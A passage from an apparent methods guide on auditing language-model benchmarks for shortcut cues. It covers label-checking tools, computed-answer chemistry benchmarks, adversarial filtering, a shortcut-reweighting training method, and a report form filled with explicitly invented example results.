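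The shortcut check greatly changes the verdict. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models found the right answer from the options alone for 83% of items. After the tool excluded items where the models had worked out the question, 6% remained.

The table compares the best single judge for each check with human labels. Because some faults are rare, it also shows how often a judge would match the labels by giving the same verdict every time.

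| Check | Judge matches people | Same verdict every time | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies online | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in student exams | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

The 82% for shortcuts measures how well the judge recognises a matching question, not whether a model took a shortcut. The human labellers decided only whether a guessed question matched the real one. A model that had memorised an item could also reproduce its question and pass this check. Like other partial-input tests, the check would miss a proxy such as shared molecules.

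BenchMarker is still useful for comparing a benchmark before and after a repair. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by language models. According to BenchMarker, the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the right answer was "zero", and a new wrong option was "does not change", which meant the same thing. GoldenSwag reduced the share of HellaSwag items with several right answers from 18% to 4%, but grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%.

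BenchMarker finds flawed items but doesn't repair them. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix the writing errors it had found in TruthfulQA, 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new error. Writing errors affected model rankings more than shortcuts did. Removing the items flagged for shortcuts left the order of ten models unchanged, while removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places.

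### Computing the answers and checking the steps

Designers can avoid wrong labels by using questions that a program can answer. Bartmann and colleagues did this in MolecularIQ, whose 5,111 questions cover 849 molecules. They drew the molecules from clusters excluded from the training data they supply to developers. They also wrote a second version of most counting questions. The first version might ask how many atoms are in rings, and the second which atoms they are. A model may get a count right by a lucky guess or from typical values, but listing the correct atoms that way is much harder.

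The best model scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on listing. Across the ten best models, about 80% of matched questions had the same outcome in both forms. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that most correct counts came from finding the right parts of the molecule. The similar scores support this, but the 80% agreement is weaker evidence because it includes questions that models failed in both forms.

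A program can also sample new molecules and calculate new answers whenever the old items become too familiar, much as ConceptARC-100's generator can produce new puzzles. The public MolecularIQ leaderboard already uses a private version of the test. New items prevent memorisation but keep any proxy built into the generator. The method also works only for properties that a program can calculate exactly, which excludes solubility, drug activity and smell, so it couldn't repair the smell benchmark.

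For tasks with several stages, designers can have a program check the intermediate steps. *From Answers to States* does this in ChemCoTBench-V2, a set of 5,620 chemistry items. The model fills in a template designed by experts, for example by naming the site of a reaction before giving the product. The benchmark scores the final answer, adherence to the template, and the chemistry in the steps separately.

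Eight models averaged 86.9% on the answer but only 29.9% on the steps when deciding whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy (93.0% and 94.3%), but GLM's steps passed 20.7% of the time and Gemini's 61.0%.

The gap between the answer score and the step score doesn't measure how many answers came from shortcuts. One wrong step fails the whole solution, so occasional errors can widen the gap even when the model took no shortcut. The step score also depends on agreement with a reference solution, which language models wrote when given the correct answer. A valid solution that used a different method could fail.

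The template can change what the benchmark measures. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 63.7% of the SMILES comparisons right when it answered directly and 86.3% with the template. The second score measures what the model can do with help organising its work, so designers should report both scores.

### Filtering out items that a model finds easy

Adversarial filtering replaces or removes items that a chosen model finds easy, on the assumption that many of them contain a cue. *SWAG* (2018) introduced the method. Its items describe a scene from a video and offer four possible endings, three of them written by a language model. The designers repeatedly trained classifiers to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the easy ones with harder ones.

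The repair did not last. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier models had scored below 60% on SWAG, but BERT soon reached 86.7%. It still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. BERT had apparently learned to recognize stylistic signs of machine-written text that the weaker classifiers had missed. Zellers and colleagues then built the HellaSwag benchmark with a better text generator and used BERT as the filter. BERT scored 47.3% on it, while people scored 95.6%. Years later, the model Chandak and colleagues trained on HellaSwag's endings alone reached 87%.

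AFLite deletes items instead of rewriting them. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies the method in detail. AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. For each item, it records how often the classifiers that did not train on that item predict its label correctly. It then deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process. On SNLI, this lowered model accuracy from 92% to 62%.

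The main objection is that the filter can't distinguish an item with a cue from an easy item without one. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 items, 35 through a proxy and 25 because it has the target ability. Filtering removes all 60, including the 25 valid ones. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this can remove all coverage of skills that the filter model has already mastered. The benchmark would then not penalize a later model that lacked those skills.

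Filtering also tunes the test against one model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite with 18 different models as the filter. The ranking of models changed with the filter, and all but the weakest models fell several places on the test they had filtered. Stronger filters also kept more of the items on which people disagreed about the right answer. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, so small chance differences could have changed the ranking.

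Using a panel of models reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. If a benchmark keeps only items that fewer than half of the panel solve, and the other members' answers leave an item at the threshold, the item stays only if the remaining model gets it wrong. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect on stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A model on an eight-member panel lost about 4.1 points compared with its score when another model took its place. On a 96-member panel, it lost 0.4. In a separate test, where four of the eight members came from one model family, other models in that family lost about 0.7 points even though they were not on the panel.

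Designers who use a filter should therefore keep some of what it removes. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) provides a normal test set alongside its filtered one. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) keeps a random 10% of the items that all the leading models answered correctly with high confidence, and removes the rest.

Filtering with a proxy-only baseline would target the cue more precisely, but it could still remove too much. Removing every item that the proxy gets right would leave only conflict items, and on a two-answer test a model can solve those by reversing the proxy. Balancing the items the proxy gets right with those it gets wrong is safer.

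### Training a model to stop using the proxy

Filtered data can also serve as training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa on all of SNLI and another on the third of it that AFLite kept. The second copy was more accurate on HANS conflict items for all three versions of the word-overlap rule. It scored 94% compared with the first copy's 88% for the broadest version, 46% compared with 28% for unbroken stretches of words, and 39% compared with 22% for complete grammatical units.

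Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, keep all the training data but change how much the model learns from each example. Their method, SART, appeared in March 2026. It uses the *gradient* of each example, which describes how the model's error on that example changes as its parameters change. SART measures A, how closely this gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient on a separate validation set. It also measures R, the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer rather than the reasoning before it. With the settings in the paper, the two combine as

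ShortcutScore = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight of the example = e^(−3 × ShortcutScore)

If A is 0.1 and R is 0.7, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the example counts for about 30% of its full weight. An example with A above 0.3 and R below 0.5 keeps its full weight.

According to the paper's formula, SART also removes the part of each suspect example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This is puzzling, because when A is small but positive, that part of the update would have helped on the validation set.

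Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks, using a model with only 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label instead followed a shortcut based on whether the first number was at least 5. The two rules conflict on 7 + 1, where the shortcut gives "yes" and the true rule gives "no". Averaged over the three tasks, SART raised accuracy on conflict items from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%, and training took about 2.5 times as long.

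The improvement is large, but SART used clean data that an auditor facing an unknown proxy would lack, since all 500 examples in each task's validation set followed the true rule. The obvious alternative is simply to train on those 500 examples, but none of the 11 comparison methods is described as doing this. The paper's search over settings also lists 74.2% on conflict items for what appear to be the same settings. Nobody has yet shown that SART works on a large language model with a naturally occurring proxy.

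In chemistry, developers can instead supervise the reasoning. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) describes Chem-R-Faithful, a model trained using checks of its reasoning against molecular structures. It made fewer fabricated claims and kept its task performance. More accurate reasoning is useful in itself, but it doesn't prove that the answers come from that reasoning.

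### Why a repaired model needs another audit

A model that stops using one proxy may rely on another. After training on filtered data, RoBERTa did well on conflict items for the broadest word-overlap rule but got most of the conflict items for the two narrower rules wrong. An auditor who tested only the broadest rule would have missed these errors. Similarly, after designers balance the number of shared molecules in the smell benchmark, a model could still compare the structures of the molecules that differ.

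The new audit needs new conflict items. If developers trained on the old ones, or used them to choose settings, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the patterns in that set. The auditor should also rerun the proxy-only baseline, because the repair may have introduced a new cue.

### A one-page report form

The auditor's report should state how the designers chose the items. Li checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that the documentation for five did not fully describe their restrictions. For a benchmark filtered by models, he recommends naming the models on the panel and their families, and stating the rule for keeping items and how it treats ties. The report should also state whether the answers being scored were used to select the items.

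Every result needs an uncertainty interval, and the report should give the number of models compared, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this luck inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

The form below is filled in for an invented benchmark, an invented model and invented results. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

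| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | SolubilityPairs (invented): 400 items, each with two molecules in SMILES. Which dissolves better in water? Guessing scores 50%. |
| Item selection | Random pairs from one database, with no filtering by models |
| Model | Model M (invented), the only model tested |
| Target | Judging relative solubility from molecular structure |
| Rivals considered | Choosing the shorter string; favouring the molecule listed first |
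| Overall score | 316 of 400: 79% (75–83%) |
| Baseline: choose the shorter string | 300 of 400: 75% (71–79%) |
| Agreement items | 264 of 300: 88% (84–91%) |
| Conflict items | 52 of 100: 52% (42–62%) |
| Chemists, agreement items | 43 of 50: 86% (74–93%) |
| Chemists, conflict items | 41 of 50: 82% (69–90%) |
| Change the order of the molecules | Choice changed in 12 of 400: 3% (2–5%) |
| Make the shorter string the longer one | Choice changed in 58 of 200: 29% (23–36%) |
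| Make the longer string even longer | Choice changed in 10 of 200: 5% (3–9%) |
| Rivals not tested | Recalling published solubilities; counting oxygen and nitrogen atoms |
| Claim the evidence allows | String length influences Model M's choices. Its score of 79% does not establish that it can judge solubility from structure. |

The 36-point gap between agreement and conflict items would not be enough to support the first part of this claim. Longer strings usually represent larger molecules, which tend to be less soluble, so the model might be using molecular size, which is chemically sound. The chemists scored similarly on both groups, so the conflict items are unlikely to be much harder.

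The two tests that lengthen strings separate text length from molecular size. They use 200 agreement items that the model had answered correctly, with the implied bonds written out, as in C-C-O for CCO. The model changed its choice far more often when the edit reversed which string was longer, so the unfamiliar notation alone can't explain the changes. But it kept its original choice in 71% of those items, and the form can't show whether it used molecular size, recalled a published value or reasoned about the structure.
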